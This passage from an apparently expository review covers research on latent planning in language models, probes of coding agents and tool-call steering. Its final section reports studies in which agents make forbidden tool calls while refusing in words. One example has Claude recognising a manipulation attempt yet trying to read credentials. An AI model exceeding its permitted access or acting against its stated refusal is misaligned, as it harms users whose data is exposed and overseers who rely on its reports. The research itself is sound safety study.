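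The "accountant" features favour "an" mostly through intermediate features that promote "an", rather than directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, and most of the effect disappeared. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it isn't looking ahead. They argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog". Similar results in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, also count against this explanation, though they came from only ten sentences.

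This kind of planning is something a good text predictor should learn. If $t$ ranges over the nouns that might come next, then

$$P(\text{an} \mid h) = \sum_t P(t \mid h)\,P(\text{an} \mid h, t)$$

so predicting the article well requires an estimate of the noun. A network that only predicts what people write would still benefit from representing "accountant" early. The pretrained versions of the Qwen-3 models were in fact slightly better at "a" and "an" than the instruction-tuned ones. Latent planning is therefore compatible with the view that an agent is still a text predictor. But it does show that the horizon of these networks can extend past the next token, in this case to a later word. That word is still text, so the result is not evidence of planning for effects.

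### Disagreement about couplets

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the same models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but its circuits differed from those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen-3 began the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that detect an approaching line ending later directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought forward the sound needed for the rhyme.

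To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The middle of the second line often changed too. The researchers then removed the last word and had the model supply it again. With the new rhyme still boosted, the altered line was no more likely to produce that rhyme than the original line was. Without the boost, the altered line usually led back to the old rhyme. The tests therefore gave little evidence of backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words to fit the ending it has planned.

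Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion after studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *What's the Plan?*. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of a couplet's first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed. In Gemma2 9B, for instance, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

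Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the first line of each couplet as well as the last word. Every model still filled in a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. When the remaining line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models filled in a word with that rhyme at similar rates. The researchers therefore call implicit planning universal.

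The two papers' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place, so the model could rhyme with it directly and had little need for hints in the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which let them detect a weak hint of the rhyme in the second, but some of that hint may come from the poem's subject rather than from planning. A poem about the evening, for example, tends to suggest "night" whatever its rhyme scheme. Both sets of results are consistent with a model in which the rhyme slightly influences the wording of the line but doesn't determine it.

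The location of the intervention also matters. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may only change the model's record of the word it has to match, which the model could use at the end of the second line without having planned anything. A newline has no sound of its own, so if the model uses rhyme information stored there, that is better evidence of preparation.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared these two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the newline, and they did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the newline activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other couplet's rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, while replacing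 the activations at the rhyme word usually changed the rhyme in all but the smallest models.

In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the final rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the newline around layer 30. Five attention heads, components that copy information between positions, account for about 90% of the effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts and measured only the final rhyme. It therefore shows that the model uses rhyme information stored at the newline, but not that the model writes towards a chosen word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do.

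The carrot couplet gave a different result in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The model completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of a plan. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. A good rhyme is therefore not evidence of planning, since a model can choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line.

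The disagreement among these rhyme studies is about how much preparation a line has to contain before it counts as planned. All of them changed activations and observed what the model wrote, so correlation versus causation is not in dispute.

### Lookahead in unexecuted code

Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in short Python programs, using a test similar to Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions. They counted a feature as planning if it promotes a later token, and if subtracting it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the program. Of 60 simple programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. In some of those 36, the subtraction had turned the output into nonsense.

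In one problem, the model has to sort a list of pairs by the second item. It writes a comma after the list's name because it still has to specify the sorting rule, `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature that promotes the "1" is already active before the comma. When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and left out the rule, so the program failed its test. The comma is useful only because of what comes after it, which makes this a small but convincing case of backward planning.

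Another of their examples is less convincing. The problem asks for the $n$-th tetrahedral number, and the model's formula contains the factor `(n+2)`. The researchers trace the plan for this "2" to a feature on the word "find" in the instructions, but that word comes before the words "tetrahedral number". A transformer's activations at one position can't depend on later text, so the feature cannot contain a plan based on the problem. Yet when the researchers subtracted it, the model wrote a faulty recursive program instead, which shows that an activation can pass a causal test for planning without being a plan.

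The pretrained version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves the choice of targets but doesn't create the ability to plan. In all these problems, the model wrote the program in one attempt without running it, whereas the agents in the next section edit real repositories.

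### What a general mechanism would look like

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning in these models is piecemeal. A large enough model learns to plan in situations common enough to affect its training loss, and it may use different circuits for different situations. Maar and colleagues consider planning universal, but their findings about circuits fit this conclusion. In four couplets written by Gemma2 9B, changing the output of two attention heads reproduced 59–93% of the effect of steering the rhyme. The heads that carry rhymes contributed little when the model answered questions, which relied mostly on other components.

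None of these experiments covers a current frontier model. The tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that more capable models can probably plan at least a line of verse ahead. But it's risky to extrapolate from size, because Llama-3.1-70B lacks the newline mechanism that the much smaller Gemma-3-27B has. Frontier models have also had far more on-policy training, which may increase planning for the reasons given earlier, and they often write out their reasoning, where a plan need not be latent. The methods also look for a particular future word, so a goal that influences many choices without leading to one telltale word would be harder to find, as Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge.

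To show that a planning mechanism is general, researchers would need to find the same connection between a target and the preparation for it in different tasks. Finding the same feature in two tasks would also not be enough, since the "accountant" features seem to represent accountants in any context, including ones with no planning.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features in different languages. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that seemed to be independent of language, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. They could also change "small" to "hot", or change the language, and leave the rest of the computation intact. According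 to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one.

Researchers should be able to separate a general planning mechanism in the same way, into a target, an operation that prepares for it, and a medium such as verse or code. They could then suppress the features that carry out the preparation in couplets while the model writes a program. If verse and code share the mechanism, the program should remain fluent but lose the parts that set up later steps.

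For tool calls, the target the model plans toward would also have to be a state of the world. Before an agent outputs `mkdir tests`, its network would need to represent the files as being in the new folder, and changing that representation should change the command. If the mechanism carries over from text, the same change should also affect the instructions the model writes when a person asks how to move the files by hand.

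## Whether lookahead carries over to code and multi-step tasks

The experiments on rhymes and articles looked for a particular later word. A coding agent that planned for effects would instead have to look ahead to a result, such as whether the tests will pass after its next few edits. Researchers have begun to search for such results in the activations of agents and of models that read code. Their studies bear on three different claims:

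- **Presence:** the model's activations contain information about a future result.
- **Use:** this information causes the model to choose one action over another.
- **Shared mechanism:** the model plans its actions with the same features and circuits that it uses to plan text.

A probe can support only the claim that the information is present in the model. A model can easily have information without using it, as most of the models Ma and Rui tested did with the coming rhyme. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the action changes. To show that text and tool use share a mechanism, they have to make the same change in both.

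### Probing coding agents for future test results

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, tested for presence in agents that edit real codebases. They ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, with up to ten attempts at each task. This produced 22,714 trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt. The median trajectory had 52 steps, with one model response per step.

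After each edit, the researchers recorded whether the new version of the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it broke a test that had passed before. They then trained probes to predict these properties from the residual stream, and evaluated the probes on tasks not in the training data.

AUC measures a probe's accuracy as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The best probes for predicting whether the current program passes its tests reached 0.83 with Qwen3.6 and 0.73 with Laguna. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.78.

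The researchers then trained a separate probe for each distance $k$ to predict what the program's test result would be $k$ steps later. The table gives approximate AUCs for Laguna.

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The figures at zero steps differ from the earlier 0.73 because this analysis left out the last 50 steps of every trajectory, which excluded all the shorter trajectories entirely. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents have a "latent programming horizon" of about 25 steps, meaning that their activations contain information about programs they have not yet written. They state that they have not shown that the agents use this information.

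### Persistence and task difficulty

Silva and colleagues do not discuss a simpler explanation for the horizon, which follows from how they labelled their data. Each step keeps the label of the agent's latest edit to the program, and the median trajectory contains only two edits. The program 25 steps from now is therefore often the same as the present one, or at least has the same test result. A probe that detects only whether the present program works would then also predict the later result, without any information about future edits.

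It is possible to calculate how much persistence this explanation needs. Suppose a probe responds only to the present label, with an AUC of $A_0$. Among programs that will pass $k$ steps from now, let $a$ be the share that already pass. Among programs that will fail then, let $b$ be the share that pass now. The probe's AUC for the later label is

$$A_k = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a - b)\left(A_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

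On SWE-Bench-Pro, a fall from 0.82 to 0.65 requires $a - b$ to be about 0.47, for example if 60% of the programs that pass later already passed ($a$), compared with 13% of those that fail later ($b$). On SWE-Bench-Verified, the required difference is only 0.19. That much persistence seems plausible for programs that agents seldom edit, but Silva and colleagues do not report $a$ and $b$, and the long trajectories in this analysis may contain more edits than the overall median of two. The calculation therefore shows only that persistence could explain the result.

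The probes may also detect what has already happened in the attempt. In these benchmarks the program starts out failing, because the task is to fix it, so just detecting whether the agent has made an edit helps predict the label. Agents also run tests as they work, and the printed results stay in the context.

Task difficulty is another possible explanation. An agent with an easy task is more likely to have a working program both now and 50 steps from now. Testing the probes on new tasks stops them from relying on memorised tasks, but they can still learn general signs of difficulty. Because a task's difficulty stays the same throughout an attempt, this part of the signal should not fade as the probes predict further ahead. That would fit the results on SWE-Bench-Pro, where accuracy levels off at about 0.60 instead of falling to 0.5.

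In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether its program would be correct. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming problems, and its first program was correct for about 40% of them. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which programs would be correct with an AUC of 0.88. Long prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.84. But length is only one sign of difficulty, and the study did not control for others, such as the benchmark's own easy, medium and hard labels.

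In the same study, the first result usually persisted. The model had up to four chances to repair each of the 266 programs that failed at first, but it repaired only 20. If solved problems count as finished, the final result matched the first for 424 of the 444 problems. A probe that predicted only the result of the first attempt would therefore have seemed to predict the result of the fifth.

Activations before generation can also indicate whether a model will need a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested six models without tools and recorded which questions they got wrong. Probes predicted these failures with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96, even though the models didn't always call a tool when they needed one. A model could make this kind of forecast by representing that a question is hard, without representing what any tool would return.

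Silva and colleagues' only control was shuffled labels, which shows that the probes weren't fitting noise but doesn't address persistence or difficulty. Their data could be used to compare attempts at the same task, which would hold difficulty fixed, and to look only at moments shortly before a test result changes, which would remove persistence. A classifier given the visible text, the step number and the number of edits would be a stronger baseline. If the probes still predicted which attempts were about to succeed, that would be good evidence that the activations contain information about future edits.

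### Probes on executed code

Predicting what a program will do is harder than predicting whether it will pass. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) ran real Python programs, recorded the final value of a variable, and tested whether probes could recover that value from the activations of four code models. Guessing among the possible values would be right 10% of the time, and probes on three of the models were right 2.8 to 3.7 times as often.

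However, a program's text usually contains a few values, and guessing one of them is right about 31% of the time. The probes' accuracy was only 0.9 to 1.2 times this stricter baseline, and for all four models the 95% confidence interval included the baseline. The probes may therefore have detected only which values were written in the code. In another task, the text described what some boxes contained and then described changes to the contents. Probes recovered the initial contents 54–87% of the time, but the current contents at most 29%.

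The results were better when the correct value did not appear in the text and a model had to work it out by following a variable through a program. When six models gave wrong answers to such problems, probes recovered the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the strict baseline, so these models do seem to represent some of a program's state. But the probes never outperformed the models' own scores for the possible answers, in which the correct value often ranked second.

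A probe may recover a result before the rest of the network can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this with 24,300 short Python programs whose output was a single digit. They took the activations at the end of a prompt and inserted them into a second prompt that contained the question but not the program, so the model's remaining layers had to produce the answer from those activations alone. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, probes could recover the answer about 11 layers before the model could produce it this way, more than a third of the network's depth.

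Sometimes the answer never reached a usable form. When the programs used three levels of function calls instead of one, the share of answers that became usable and stayed correct fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, although probes could recover the answer at a similar depth. When the researchers copied the early activations into the last few layers for some of the failures, the model gave the correct answer 22–38% of the time. The information could therefore affect the output, but in the normal run it had not.

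In both studies, the model was given the complete program and only had to state a result. An agent also has to compare the results of different actions and choose between them.

### Action values that do not determine the action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that choose between actions represent action values and whether they use them. Action value is a concept from reinforcement learning, where it means the future reward expected after taking an action. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks, and defined the value differently for each task.

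In the grid task, the agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five map with hidden obstacles. It could see only the neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed everything it had discovered so far. The researchers valued each move by the length of the shortest path remaining after it, treating unknown cells as free.

The other task was WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent searches for a product that fits a description and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches. WebShop has no map of the best actions, so the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the same model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the rewards. They compared only product clicks because there are too many possible searches to list. The standard error of an average can be as high as 0.08, so the estimates for products with similar values may be in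 the wrong order.

The researchers trained probes to identify the better action from the model's activations at the prompt, before the model wrote its choice. The table shows how often the probes and the model were right.

| Task and model | Both right | Probe right, action wrong | Probe wrong, action right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
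| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

The evidence that lookahead is present is fairly strong in the grid. The probes remained accurate when an obstacle forced a detour, where a rule based on straight-line distance to the goal gives the wrong answer. Yet the agents often moved back and forth between the same cells, and Qwen2.5-7B did this at least once on 81% of the maps.

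The information can influence a model's output even when the model chooses the wrong action. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose the correct option is either A or B. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when it is not. It chooses A every time, although you could always determine the correct option from B's score. Similarly, an action's value could slightly raise the model's preference for a good move without outweighing, say, a tendency to repeat earlier moves.

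In WebShop, though, the table suggests that the decoded value had very little influence on the model's choice. If it had determined the choice, the probe and the model would usually have been right or wrong together. This happened in only 48–51% of states, about what one would expect from two unrelated choices.

To test directly whether the model uses the decoded values, Luo and colleagues changed its activations. Moving them along the direction the probe had learned had limited and inconsistent effects on the model's preferences. They then tried directions based on naturally occurring differences. In the grid, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked, and learned how the activations changed along with the decoded values. In WebShop, they compared the activations for products with different estimated values. Adding these differences in the later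 layers shifted the model towards the action the probe favoured. Shuffled or random changes of the same size did not do this consistently.

The researchers then chose a preferred action with the probe and used the natural differences to push the model towards it. On 100 grid maps, success rose from 14% to 30% with Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% with GPT-OSS-20B, and from 59% to 68% with Qwen2.5-32B. Average reward in WebShop also rose for all three models, and it rose most for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.358 to 0.452. In the grid, the researchers also replaced moves into walls or known obstacles with the best-scoring valid move. If they did this only in the steered runs, it may account for part of the gain in the grid.

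These interventions show that activations associated with value can change an agent's choice, but not that value itself was the cause. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that marking a cell as blocked changes much more in the network than the decoded length of the remaining path. The intervention might just make the model treat one direction as blocked. Because an unmodified agent so often chose against the decoded value, the results are better evidence that an agent can use value than that it normally does.

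### Choosing a tool without foreseeing its effect

Some of the clearest interventions concern whether a model calls a tool, but they change the action and not a forecast of its result. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool. Before the models had written any of their reasoning, the probes reached an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. Moving the activations towards or away from a tool call changed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

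In one of their examples, a user asks the model to play a song, but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it cannot play music. When its activations are moved towards a tool call, it instead reasons that it should set the volume to 100, and makes that call. The intervention made the model more likely to act, even though the action could not play the song. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, covered in the next section, describes a similar tool-call vector that works across different tools and kinds of request.

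The same limitation applies to the choice between tools. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two of these averages to the model's activations switched it to a chosen tool in 56–78% of the pairs they tested, across eight models. When they switched the model to a music tool on a request to translate "hello" into French, it called the tool with "hello" as the name of a song. The model had adapted the call to the new tool's format, but it could have done so from the tool's name alone. Supplying the name without changing any activations had a similar effect.

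The probing results also show how easily one can mistake the subject of a request for a plan. A separate program that saw only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as a probe of the model's activations did. The switching experiments are stronger evidence of planning, because switching still worked about half the time when all the tools concerned air travel. But it never worked between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose representations were nearly identical.

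### Whether text and actions share a mechanism

No published study appears to have found a planning feature in text and then removed it while the same model used a tool. Nainani and colleagues came closest by applying one causal test to both verse and short programs. Gemma-2-2B showed no plan for the ending of the carrot couplet, but it did plan some of its code. For example, when it had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, a feature that promotes the word "sort" was active before it wrote the first line. When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model wrote a different program that didn't sort the digits and failed the tests.

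This result is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, since the model planned in code but not in the couplet. But the study used only one couplet, and a model may be able to plan in verse without always doing so. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when the model planned, even among similar programming problems.

A model's mechanisms can also differ between two ways of writing the same program. Chen and colleagues compared programs that used a loop with equivalent programs that wrote out each repetition. Probes could recover the answer at similar depths in both versions, but the answer more often became usable in the loop version. For one group of programs, the researchers traced the difference to the late MLP layers. Copying the outputs of two of these layers from the loop version into the written-out version closed 83% of the gap in the correct answer's score but corrected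 only 13 of 70 wrong answers. If rewriting a loop can change the model's computation this much, a difference between text and tool use might also come from the format rather than execution.

### How to test for a shared mechanism

A direct test could start from the earlier example of asking a model how to move test files into a new folder by hand. The researchers would look for a feature that is active before the first command and represents the files as being in that folder. Removing it should make the model leave out `mkdir tests` while its answer stays fluent. Replacing it with the corresponding feature for a compressed archive should make the model suggest `zip` instead. The replacement matters because the programming studies produced at least one feature that passed a removal test without containing a plan. The researchers would then make the same changes in four matched conditions:

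| Condition | Form of the command | What the prompt states |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Ordinary text | A person will run the commands |
| Advice in tool format | Same format as a tool call | A person will run the commands |
| Fake tool | Tool call | The tool records commands but does not run them |
| Real tool | Tool call | The tool runs commands |

The prompt has to state which tool is fake, because identical prompts would produce identical activations.

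To measure how well the feature carries over, let $\Delta$ be the drop in the probability of `mkdir tests` when the researchers remove the feature, minus the drop when they remove a random feature of similar strength. The transfer from advice to tool use is then

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{real tool}}}{\Delta_{\text{advice}}}$$

Suppose that in the advice condition, removing the feature lowers the probability from 90% to 40%, while removing a random feature lowers it to 85%. Then $\Delta_{\text{advice}}$ is 45 percentage points. If, with the real tool, removing the feature lowers the probability from 90% to 45% and removing a random feature again lowers it to 85%, $\Delta_{\text{real tool}}$ is 40 points and $T$ is about 0.89. The model would be using largely the same feature in both settings. A value near zero would suggest separate mechanisms, provided the removal had worked.

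The condition with advice in tool format controls for formatting, because features can depend on it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an intervention that reduced a web agent's references to nonexistent page elements by up to 85%, but became much less effective when the list of possible actions was numbered text instead of JSON. If a planning feature stopped working in both the tool-format advice and the real tool calls, the format would be the likely cause. If it stopped working only in the tool calls, the cause would more likely be something about acting.

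Comparing the real and fake tools would help to show what the feature represents. If it represents the future state of the disk, it should be less active with the fake tool, which moves no files. If it represents the usual order of commands, it should be about equally active with both. The comparison would therefore help to show whether the model plans for text or for effects. A high value of $T$ would not settle that question, because a model could plan the wording of advice and of tool calls in the same way.

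The researchers would also need to check that they had removed the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a probe for programs that cheat by storing the answers to visible tests. Removing the 50 features that seemed most important changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on a simplified reconstruction of the activations, but only 2.1% on the original activations. Most of the information had remained in parts of the activations that the features didn't capture. Information about a planned target could remain in the same way, so if removing a planning feature had no effect on tool use, the researchers should train a new probe on the altered activations to see whether it can still recover the target.

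Running the experiment on one model before and after training on executed attempts would test whether that training creates a new planning mechanism or strengthens one the model already had for text. The researchers would have to find the features again after training, because an old feature could seem to have lost its role in planning when the model had only changed how it represents the same information. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on code and found that the accuracy of a probe from the start of training fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of new probes trained at each stage fell only to 79%.

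## Whether refusals learned in text govern tool calls

If a model refuses harmful requests because it predicts the effects of complying, it should refuse to carry them out through tool calls at least as often as it refuses to describe them in a chat. But most safety training has taught models to write refusals in conversations, and a model could learn that without learning to withhold a harmful tool call. In 2026, several groups tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also withhold the corresponding tool calls.

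### The vector that starts a tool call

An agent that refuses a request has to answer in words instead of calling a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* traces this choice in Qwen3-8B, which opens every tool call with the same marker, so its first token shows whether it is calling a tool. The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, and kept only the pairs in which the model called a tool for a verb like "write" and answered in words for a verb like "discuss". They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

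They then averaged the difference between the two versions in the residual stream at the end of the prompt, in layer 24:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{write}} - h_i^{\text{discuss}}\right)$$

Adding $\mu$ to the "discuss" prompts in the test set made the model start a tool call every time, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts stopped every call. After the researchers adjusted its length, the same vector also started and stopped web searches, database queries and emails. In long telecom tasks with 16 to 43 tools, adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls, while subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length did almost nothing. Six other models had a similar vector, although it transferred less well in Granite-3.3-8B.

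The researchers also removed parts of the text that comes before the request, to see what makes the model call tools. The table gives the average probability of a call.

| Text before the request | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| The same without the format template | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
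| The same without the tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

The format template, which shows the model how to write a call, makes calling a tool the model's default. The tool descriptions make the model more sensitive to the request, and words like "discuss" activate features that suppress that default. When the researchers switched off five of these features, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" requests.

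The network therefore represents whether its output will be an action, in much the same way for different actions. The vector works equally well for searches that retrieve information and emails that send it, so it can't by itself represent an action's effect, and it isn't evidence that the network predicts that effect. The vector may only select one of two output formats, since the researchers didn't test whether the calls used a suitable tool, had valid arguments or completed the task.

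*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) comes closer to measuring foresight. Tatsat and Shater trained probes on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to predict, before each tool call, whether the call would be low, medium or high risk. But they assigned the risk labels using keywords for kinds of action, mostly counting look-ups as low risk and outbound messages as high, so a probe could succeed by detecting which kind of tool the model was about to use. They also removed features only from the probe's input, which shows what the probe relies on but not what causes the call.

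### Refusing in words and calling the tool

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for runs in which a model makes a forbidden tool call and also tells the user that it can't help. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on simulated jobs in six fields such as finance and law. The tool descriptions stated that the tools accessed sensitive data, and fixed rules determined which calls were forbidden. They ran the same requests under three system prompts: one neutral, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. There were 17,420 runs in total.

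Even with the safety prompt, models refused but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with harmful requests. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had also made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%), compared with 7% for Claude.

These runs are less contradictory than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply for refusals, after all the tool calls. A model could look up a record, find that it contains private data, and decline to pass it on. The look-up would still break the rules, but the model would have treated disclosing the data, rather than accessing it, as the harm. Cartagena and Teixeira think such exploration is an unlikely explanation when a run contains only one forbidden call, as 167 of the 219 did, but a model that looked up one record and then refused to share it would produce exactly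 that kind of run.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, give better evidence on timing. They gave seven open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a harmful request, a web address and a tool that fetches the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, which is hard to explain as a change of mind after reading the page. However, fetching a page does little harm in itself, so a model could fetch it and refuse the rest of the request without contradicting itself.

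A model can also seem to avoid harmful tool calls because it makes few calls of any kind. In Cartagena and Teixeira's runs with the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls 80% of the time, while the other models did so 21–33% of the time. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Nawal and colleagues found an extreme case in Mistral-7B. Given harmful requests, it fetched the page only 8% of the time but gave a harmful answer without fetching it 59.5% of the time.

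Sometimes a model recognises the problem and acts anyway. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt to manipulate it and that it should not help bypass security. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and tried to read four sets of credentials. The controls blocked the calls in that run, but some of the other runs had no controls. The model seems to have considered the danger and left it to another part of the system, so this failure doesn't look like a safety signal that never reached the tool call.

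Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls come from partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly affected the process that produces text. Their results show that the separation is far from complete. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt raised the share of runs without forbidden calls in every model, and in GPT-5.2 the share rose from 31% to 73%. In Nawal and colleagues' study, models also called the tool less often for harmful requests (8–90%) than for benign requests to summarise the same pages (95–100%).

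### Requests that models refuse in chat

A more direct test is to take requests that a model refuses in chat and make them again with tools available. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. These formed groups of three, with one chat prompt and two tool prompts based on the same harmful or benign intent. One of the tool prompts put extra pressure on the model. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, for example ones that left out a required authorisation. Gupta and colleagues measured

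$$P(\text{unsafe call with tools} \mid \text{refusal in chat})$$

so that a model that seldom refuses in chat doesn't automatically get a high or low score. With ordinary tool prompts, the result ranged from 10% to 52%.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the refused requests | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
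| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

Command R's low score again reflects low tool use. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The last column comes from an experiment on the models' activations. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the residual stream controls much of the refusal behaviour in chat models. Gupta and colleagues estimated this direction in each model by subtracting the average activation on benign chat prompts from the average on harmful ones. Activation along the direction was lower on tool prompts than on chat prompts in every model except Llama-3.1-70B. Low activation predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86.

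They then restored the activation to its value on the matching chat prompt. In four of the five models, this prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls. It worked far better in Gemma, but Gemma made few unsafe calls to begin with. In all the models, most of the prevented calls were replaced by no tool call at all rather than by a safer one. When the altered models did call a tool, 80–96% of their calls were still unsafe. Stronger changes could remove nearly all unsafe calls, but they also removed most of the useful ones or made the output incoherent.

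The refusal signal may affect whether a model acts but not how safely it acts. However, the limited effect may partly reflect a poor estimate of the signal. Removing the direction should make a model refuse less, but Qwen and Gemma refused more when Gupta and colleagues removed it. The experiment also changed only one number in one layer, so it could have missed other parts of the refusal mechanism.

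Nawal and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from each model's written replies. In all seven models, it pointed partly opposite to the direction associated with calling the tool, which suggests that refusing and withholding a call are related internally. But moving activations along the refusal direction reduced harmful calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, increased them by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B, and had no clear effect in three models.

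### How much the wording explains

Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts don't mention tools, while their tool prompts name particular tools to use, so a request for help with a goal becomes an instruction to carry out a step. The researchers describe the failure as intrinsic to the tool-call setting, but acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording.

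Naming the tools may not matter much. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each scenario in two versions, one that named the tools and one that gave only the goal. The difference was significant only for GPT-5.2, at 10 percentage points.

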